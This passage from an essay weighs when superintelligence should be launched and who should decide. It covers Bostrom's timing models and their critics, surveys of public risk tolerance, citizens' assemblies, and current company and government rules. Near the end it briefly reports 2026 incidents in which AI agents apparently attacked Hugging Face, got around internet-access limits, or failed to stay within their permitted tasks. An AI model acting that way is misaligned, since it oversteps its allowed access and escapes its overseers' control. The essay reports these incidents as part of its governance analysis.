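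Bostrom then adds three features that make the model more realistic. People may care less about welfare further in the future, so he discounts it by 3% a year. Life after a successful launch may be better as well as longer, and he considers the case in which it is twice as good. Finally, an extra year may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He models this with a relative risk aversion of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer lives. The next table shows the effect of adding these features cumulatively, for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

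| Model | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And diminishing returns | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting alone removes more than half of the tolerated risk in the simplest test. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, compared with 18 for a life expectancy of 40. But if life after success is twice as good, discounting shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

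Unlike the simplest test, the waiting times are distorted by the assumption of a constant death rate of 1/40 a year. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die in the first year. The true number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, so the model overstates the deaths during a short delay more than threefold. With a death rate of 1% a year, which is closer to what people now alive will face over the next two decades, the first model's best wait rises from 9.4 years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 8%.

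### Fast development, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that.

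Suppose that research lowers a 50% risk by 5% a year before such a system exists and by 70% in the first year afterwards. A year's delay would then reduce the risk to 47.5% if it came before the system existed, or to 15% if it came just after. The same number of people would die during either delay. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

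Safety tests strengthen the case for a late pause, provided that developers act on the results. In another version of the model, nobody knows the risk at first, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. However, these tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

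Changes in ordinary death rates would alter the timing too. If weaker AI made war or biological attacks more likely, waiting would become more dangerous. If medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait much longer. For example, if age-related decline slowed by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a ten-year delay would now.

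Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and give up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up, but companies that are racing each other may have little lead to give up.

### Priority for the worse off

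The best time to launch differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live five more years should want an immediate launch. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13%.

Bostrom argues that a prioritarian planner would usually launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. The nine-person example doesn't show this effect because it assigns Halt the same value for everyone.

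The result depends on who counts as badly off. If a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, the young are worse off because they might die before reaching that age. A planner who held this view would wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people value their remaining time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds were willing to give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

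### What people want besides a long life

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, and that many also care about future generations. He thinks people would be incredulous if asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but a planner who ignores such preferences needs a reason to think people are mistaken about what they want.

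Häggström also criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. The surgery comparison makes this omission more striking, because surgeons need their patients' consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks that superintelligence should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom thinks people's concerns for each other roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want a faster launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. That may be true among the living, but it does not apply to concern for people who are not yet born, since they can't want anything for us in return.

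Even moderate concern for later generations could roughly double the wait before launch. In the first model, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people who launch at the best time for themselves, after 9.4 years, can expect about 910 years of life. If they gave up a tenth of that to protect later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

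Another objection is that the test can approve a launch that is certain to kill most people. Bostrom notes that *p* can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 more years each. Average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would pass. Few people would accept that bargain, even if everyone faced the same odds beforehand.

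In a note introducing an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says a full judgment would have to include other important factors. He has told critics there that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments already spend far more on the living than on future generations. Current spending doesn't show that governments should stake humanity's survival on the same priorities.

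Häggström dismisses the paper's explicit limits as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. This criticism seems too harsh, because philosophers routinely work out what one moral view implies. But anyone who uses the 97% figure in a policy debate should state that it leaves out everyone not yet alive.

### Counting future generations

If humanity survives for another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and an average lifespan of 80 years, about 100 trillion people are still to be born. That is 12,500 for every person alive today. If they all count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a trillion lives on average. A year's delay would deprive about 62 million people of the chance of a longer life. On this simple count, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 1.6 million.

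Delay also has a downside for future generations, because something else might destroy humanity before the launch. Suppose other dangers create a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and a successful launch would end them. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival can use the same formula, replacing people's death rate with humanity's yearly risk of extinction. The table compares the results for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

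| Whose interests count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| A person with 5 years left to live | none | 50% |
| The average person in Bostrom's model | 9.4 years | 19% |
| A person with 60 years left to live | 13 years | 13% |
| Living people who would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations | 20 years | 6% |
| Humanity as a whole, if only its survival matters | 38 years | 0.9% |

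The accepted risk ranges from 50% to below 1%, even though the technology and the danger are the same in every row. Bostrom himself has argued for a view like the one in the last row. He showed in 2003 that if every possible future person counts, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

People who reject this view often say that morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people, since someone who never exists can't miss the life they might have had. But this seems to imply that human extinction would be almost harmless if everyone alive agreed to have no more children and lived well. Many people would consider that a great loss, even though it would wrong nobody in particular.

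A planner can also count future people but give them less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 100 trillion future people count for about as much as 10 billion living today. That is little more than one generation of the present size, but adding one such generation nearly doubled the best level of safety spending in Jones's model. People's own choices don't settle the right rate. Baum cites a review of 41 studies whose estimates of the rate people use ranged from −6%, which gives the future more weight than the present, to infinity, which gives the future no weight.

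### Can faster growth protect the future?

Concern for future generations can sometimes favour faster technological progress over delay. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell study how the speed of progress affects the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", when its technology is advanced enough to destroy it but it lacks the wealth or willingness to pay for enough protection. Faster progress could shorten this period.

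Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that creates a hazard of 1% a year. At normal speed the stage lasts 20 years, and the total risk is 18%. If progress is twice as fast and the yearly hazard stays the same, the stage lasts 10 years and the total risk is just under 10%.

Growth also helps because richer people are willing to spend more on safety, for the same reason that Jones's planner becomes more cautious as consumption rises. With good policy, the hazard first rises as technology advances and then falls. Faster growth can therefore increase near-term danger while lowering the total risk.

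This argument works best when the danger comes from having a technology, such as nuclear weapons, for a long time, and is weaker when the danger comes from developing something too quickly. If doubling the speed also doubled the hazard in the example, the total risk would stay at about 18%. If it quadrupled the hazard, the risk would rise to 34%. Moving faster also can't prevent a catastrophe if the next stage is no safer than the present one, because a constant hazard eventually causes one.

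The second kind of danger seems more important for AI. Many warnings are about the first launch of a system that nobody can control, and that risk depends on how much safety research is done before the launch. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's result supports faster progress in general, and spending the proceeds on safety, better than it supports a faster launch of superintelligence.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

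A planner can give weight to the welfare of children and foreigners without giving them a vote or asking what they want. Many supporters of democracy think this isn't enough. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it, which would give the whole world a say in how much AI risk any country creates.

The principle is hard to apply because whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the group must therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Taken strictly, this could give everyone on Earth a vote on almost everything. That is absurd for a local bus route but much more reasonable for AI, since everyone alive could die if a country chose Fast.

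A society could instead give a say only to people who must obey the resulting laws. That would exclude foreigners from most decisions about American AI companies, although an AI catastrophe would kill them too. Foreigners also have an interest in AI's benefits, so a country that consulted them would have to listen to sick people abroad who wanted faster AI development as well as to those who wanted it to stop.

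No existing institution could hold such a vote fairly. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A worldwide referendum would treat people equally, but many governments don't let their citizens vote freely.

People who are not yet born pose a deeper problem, because they can't vote and today's choice determines which of them will ever exist. If each of 100 trillion future people had a vote, they would outvote the living whenever the two groups disagreed, and someone alive today would have to cast their votes for them.

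### Speaking for people who can't vote

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Baum thinks excluding them may do little harm if their parents have standing, because parents care about their children's future. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents also vote on their children's behalf. This would give more weight to people with many years left, although sick parents of young children might still want fast development.

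Future generations need representatives other than their parents. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies and review their decisions but can't overrule them. Such offices are easy to abolish. Israel's parliament let its commission for future generations lapse after one five-year term, and Hungary merged its independent commissioner's office into a general ombudsman's office after less than four years.

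There is some evidence that representatives can change decisions. In a laboratory game reported by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in 2017, groups could take more money for themselves or leave more for later groups. When one member had to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups left more, compared with 28% otherwise. However, the stakes were small sums of money, and nobody had to give up medical treatment that might have saved their life.

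A society would also have to decide how many votes the representatives get. If the nine people added one representative who always voted for Halt, Slow would still beat Halt by six votes to four. With four such representatives, Halt would win by seven to six, just as it did with the four foreigners. The society couldn't set the number by counting people, because counting future people would give the representatives all the power and counting only the living would give them none.

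AI systems may one day have a claim to standing too. Baum reports a proposal to recognise a system's legal rights if it can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue a group's benefit. Others argue that nobody should build systems with such a claim. If people do build them, a company could outvote humanity by running 10 billion copies of one system, if each copy had a vote. But denying all the copies a vote might be a serious injustice if they had interests of their own.

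The difficulty would remain if the copies' welfare counted but they had no votes. A planner who counted them equally with people might accept human extinction if enough contented AI systems survived it. The same would be true of a planner who valued each copy at a hundredth of a person, once there were more than 100 equally well-off copies for every human.

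## What the public wants and who decides now

Once a society decides whose preferences count, it has to find out what those people want. Surveys are the cheapest way to ask. But most pollsters ask about the pace of AI or about regulation, and hardly any ask how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept.

### Most people think AI is moving too fast

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 American adults by the polling organisation Pew. In February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

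Other polls give similar results. In a poll that YouGov (2026) ran for The Economist around the start of June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying so. The overall figure had been 71% a few weeks earlier, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), so a change of a few points between polls means little. *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by a campaign group called the Safe AI Campaign, puts the share in Australia at almost two thirds.

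These answers don't show what level of risk people would accept. Australians' main worries in the campaign's survey were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse, and a person can want slower development for those reasons without thinking about extinction. The question about pace also doesn't mention the disadvantages of slowing down. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of Americans consider it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. Someone who wants both slower development and national leadership might support a treaty that slows every country but oppose their own country slowing down alone.

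In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

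People chose proposals that favoured safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation (roughly 56% of the time against 44%), a clear but not overwhelming preference. This was about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, where the main dangers fall well short of extinction.

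### How much risk would people accept?

The most direct evidence comes from Australia. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes a survey of 933 people that he and his colleagues at the University of Queensland carried out. Some of its questions offered people a trade:

- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
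- A majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

These people are far more cautious than Bostrom's calculations for the living would justify. Half of the Australians refused a 1% risk, even when the benefits included an end to climate change. Bostrom's simplest test would allow a risk of up to 33% if success added 20 years to people's lives. His basic formula also implies that people shouldn't wait at all if waiting ten years would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, because progress at that rate justifies a delay only while the risk is above about 9.5%.

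Respondents may care about future generations, as Häggström suspected without a survey to cite, or they may have doubted that AI would deliver the promised benefits. The answers can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because better evidence about the benefits would change the minds of only those who doubted them.

If half of a population refuses a 1% risk, a majority vote would probably reject the 2% risk of Slow for the same benefits, and a 90% consent threshold would allow much less risk. But it would be unwise to set a national risk level this way. In the same survey, 94% said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. At that rate, 1,000 flights would carry a total risk of about 1 in 30,000, and a 1% risk is 300 times higher. If the half who did not refuse the 1% risk would accept it,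 at least 44% of respondents both wanted AI to be at least as safe as aviation and would accept a risk far above that level.

The headline figure of 4,000 is also doubtful. Noetel compares a risk per flight with forecasters' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, which range from 2% to 12%, and doesn't explain how he converts one into the other.

Majorities supported both a ten-year and a 50-year delay, so some people may have been expressing general alarm instead of weighing the drawbacks of a delay against its benefits. The questions also stated that a delay would work, which no government can guarantee. No survey has yet produced a reliable figure for the risk the public would accept. The Australian answers are better evidence that many people would give up a great deal for safety than that they would accept a risk of at most 1%.

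### How the question changes the answer

Answers about the likelihood of a catastrophe depend heavily on how the question is worded. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% of Australians in October 2025 said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports an earlier survey that asked about a 50-year period and offered a scale of likelihood. About a third called extinction by AI at least "moderately likely". Calling extinction moderately likely is a stronger claim than saying there is a risk, but more people agreed with it, perhaps because the period was longer.

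Researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, while 58% mentioned climate change. People who rarely think about AI causing human extinction may still call it likely once an interviewer brings it up.

Asking for a percentage creates other problems. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* warns that respondents may not understand what their probabilities imply, and that the options offered could strongly affect their answers. If the lowest option is "0–10%", someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 must tick the same box as someone who thinks it is 1 in 12, although they should want very different policies. The choice of average also matters. If 95 people put the risk at 0.1% and five put it at 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.6%.

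The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results even more than how they answer. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster was between 40% and 60% before the discussion began. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to the question's wording, the use of ranges instead of exact numbers, and two years of progress in AI.

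Surveys of experts have the same weakness. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the existential threat was real, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About 20,000 researchers received an invitation and 2,778 answered, so the results could be misleading if many others refused for the same reason.

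Many people also know little about AI. More than 60% of Australians report low knowledge of it, according to Melbourne Business School. But the evidence suggests that ignorance is not the main reason for the public's caution. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it. In the Pew survey, Americans under 30 stood out for their use of AI, but 48% of them expected it to harm society, compared with 37% of those 50 or over.

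### Whom would people trust with the decision?

Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 American voters and about 120 AI experts "who should manage risks from advanced AI?" (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and NGOs. About 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts chose technology companies. The experts who answered may not be representative, since the researchers had written to 8,000.

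Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, Chinese people preferred national regulation, and people in the other five countries preferred international regulation. Americans may have become less keen on international control, or they may answer differently when they compare whole proposals. If the publics of the two leading AI powers are the least interested in shared control, their governments will face little domestic pressure to agree on a common risk level.

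Many people also distrust the institutions that would have to act. In the Pew survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop AI responsibly. In Noetel's survey, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. Despite their distrust of government, 74% of Australians worried that it would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, when they had to choose.

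The evidence is mixed on whether trust affects support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found neither link in the seven countries they studied. Both studies found that people who see AI as risky want stricter rules, so a serious accident could change public opinion quickly.

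### What deliberation can add

People usually answer a survey in minutes, without hearing opposing arguments. A citizens' assembly gives its members more time. Organisers select them by lot, often adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and education. The members question experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Some citizens' assemblies have led to changes in law. In Ireland, 99 citizens studied the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 64% of those who voted recommended allowing abortion for any reason. The government then held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters chose to lift the ban. France's assembly on climate change had less success. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of its 150 members unaltered, but the government later dropped or weakened many of them.

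On AI, most of the large exercises have been run by the companies themselves. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes several:

- In 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, dealt with AI chatbots.
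- In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. A model trained on these principles was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own.
- In the same year, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public views on AI.

None of these exercises asked people how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, and none bound the company that paid for it. In January 2026, Anthropic published new principles for its Claude models, written by a small team with advice from some outside experts and the model itself. Belgium's government used a more traditional method in 2024, a panel of 60 people chosen by lot. The panel drew up recommendations on AI for the European Union, but it had no power over policy either.

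It is hard to predict what an assembly on AI risk would decide. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that people often become more concerned and more willing to act when they study an issue closely, and cites climate assemblies that recommended sweeping changes. But those assemblies dealt with a danger that scientists had measured for decades. Members of an AI assembly would hear experts whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100 or more, and the choice of speakers could decide which way members' views shifted.

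Landemore thinks AI may be advancing too fast for a global citizens' assembly to come first. She proposes that AI companies use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Online discussions between people would then improve the result, and local, national and global assemblies would revise it later. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that a chatbot could distort what people tell it.

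The first of these problems is serious even in the United States, where 49% of adults use chatbots and adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. A consultation through chatbots would miss about half of American adults, including many of the old and sick people who may have the most to gain from fast medical progress. It would also let AI companies collect and summarise the public's views on whether they should slow down.

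### Experts, elected politicians or the public?

Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk, argue that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour". They give three reasons. Human extinction concerns everyone, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling argument. Large, diverse groups make better judgments than small groups of similar people. And voters can restrain leaders who would take extreme measures, whether to develop a technology or to prevent a disaster.

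Their second reason relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. But in that model, everyone recognises a better answer when somebody finds it. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way, so diversity may bring in more ideas about what could go wrong without helping people tell which are right.

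The argument about restraint is stronger. Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and that citizens are often more averse to risk than their governments. They also warn that fear of extinction can help governments justify secrecy and emergency powers, as the nuclear threat did in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg offer some support from AI policy, where they found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. This fits Growiec and Prettner's guess that the leaders likely to decide on AI are less cautious than the public. However, the finding concerns ordinary regulation and covers elites in general rather than heads of government or AI companies.

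The case for letting experts decide is that the public can't assess the danger. A voter can't tell whether a new training method makes an AI system more likely to deceive its operators, and much of the relevant evidence is confidential or changes from month to month. Voters can also be too cautious. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people think the public has been far too fearful of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If AI could cure common diseases, the same caution could result in many preventable deaths.

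Unlike experts or assemblies, elected politicians can negotiate with other countries, weigh AI against everything else a government must pay for, and be voted out if they choose badly. But voters weigh many issues at once, so a government can win an election while holding a view on AI that most of its voters reject. The prospect of losing the next election is also a weak deterrent to taking a risk of extinction.

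It seems best for experts to estimate the risk of each path and for citizens or their representatives to decide how much risk the benefits are worth. The size of the risk is a question of fact, but knowing how AI works gives nobody special authority to decide whether the risk is worth taking. This division is imperfect, because experts who disagree must still decide how cautious an estimate to report. Publishing the whole range of estimates would at least stop them from making the public's decision by choosing a single number.

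### Could someone manipulate the result?

Anyone who asks the public what it wants can influence the answer. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to bias AI systems built to follow society's combined values. The designers could count only their allies' values, ask loaded questions or combine the answers in a way that favours one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. Outsiders could hack the system, spread false information or keep their opponents from taking part, in the worst case by killing them.

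Most of these methods would also work on a survey, an assembly or a referendum about AI risk. For example, the Australian question described a ten-year delay that reduces the risk from 5% to 0.5%. A company that wanted faster development could instead ask whether people would support a ten-year delay during which about 620 million people will die, many of them from diseases that AI might cure. Both descriptions could be accurate, but people would probably be much less likely to support the delay if they were given the second.

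Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad. Deriving it from the public's combined values would be circular, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be. He counts education and honest argument as manipulation too, so the aim cannot be to leave people's opinions untouched. For AI risk, a reasonable standard would be that supporters and opponents of fast development can both accept the process before they know the result. An independent body could choose the participants by lot, both sides could approve the briefing together, and the organisers could test several wordings of each question and publish all the answers.

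The danger of manipulation doesn't justify leaving the decision to experts or ministers, because a company that wants a higher risk level would find it easier to hire or lobby 20 officials than to mislead 20 million voters. Baum's warning applies most strongly to the consultations that AI companies run themselves. He compares biased designs to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

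### Who has been deciding

None of the main decisions about dangerous AI in 2025 and 2026 specifies what probability of catastrophe society should accept. The decisions differ in who made them and who could overrule them.

| Decision | Who made it | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Each company | The company itself, and regulators where a law applies |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
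| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Its signatories | Nobody needs to, because it binds no one |
| White House accord, 2026 | The American president and six companies | Any company, by ignoring it |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments | EU courts, or a new EU law |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature and governor | Courts, or Congress through a federal law |

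A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks set limits on capabilities and use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave none of the seven companies it graded more than a D for planning against existential risks. The institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, also found that only three of them reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

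Companies can change their frameworks when the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026. It paused part of its training for two weeks after finding that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved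 the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). These decisions show that a leading company can slow down despite competition, but OpenAI will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to start again.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would take that decision away from companies. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This resembles a consent threshold with Halt as the default, but the statement doesn't specify how many scientists or members of the public must agree, or in which countries. A poll the institute published at about the same time found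 that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe or should never be built. Many of those people might withhold consent even if scientists reached a consensus.

Companies agreed to much less in the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

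The EU's AI Act legally requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. Companies can comply by following a code of practice, which tells them to define in advance which risks they consider acceptable and to go ahead only if a model meets that standard. The company therefore proposes the risk level, but the European Commission can demand changes, restrict a model, or have it withdrawn from the European market. Of all these arrangements, this one gives a public authority the most power to reject a developer's choice.

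American state laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, rely mainly on disclosure. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, and it gives no official the power to stop a release because the risk is too high.
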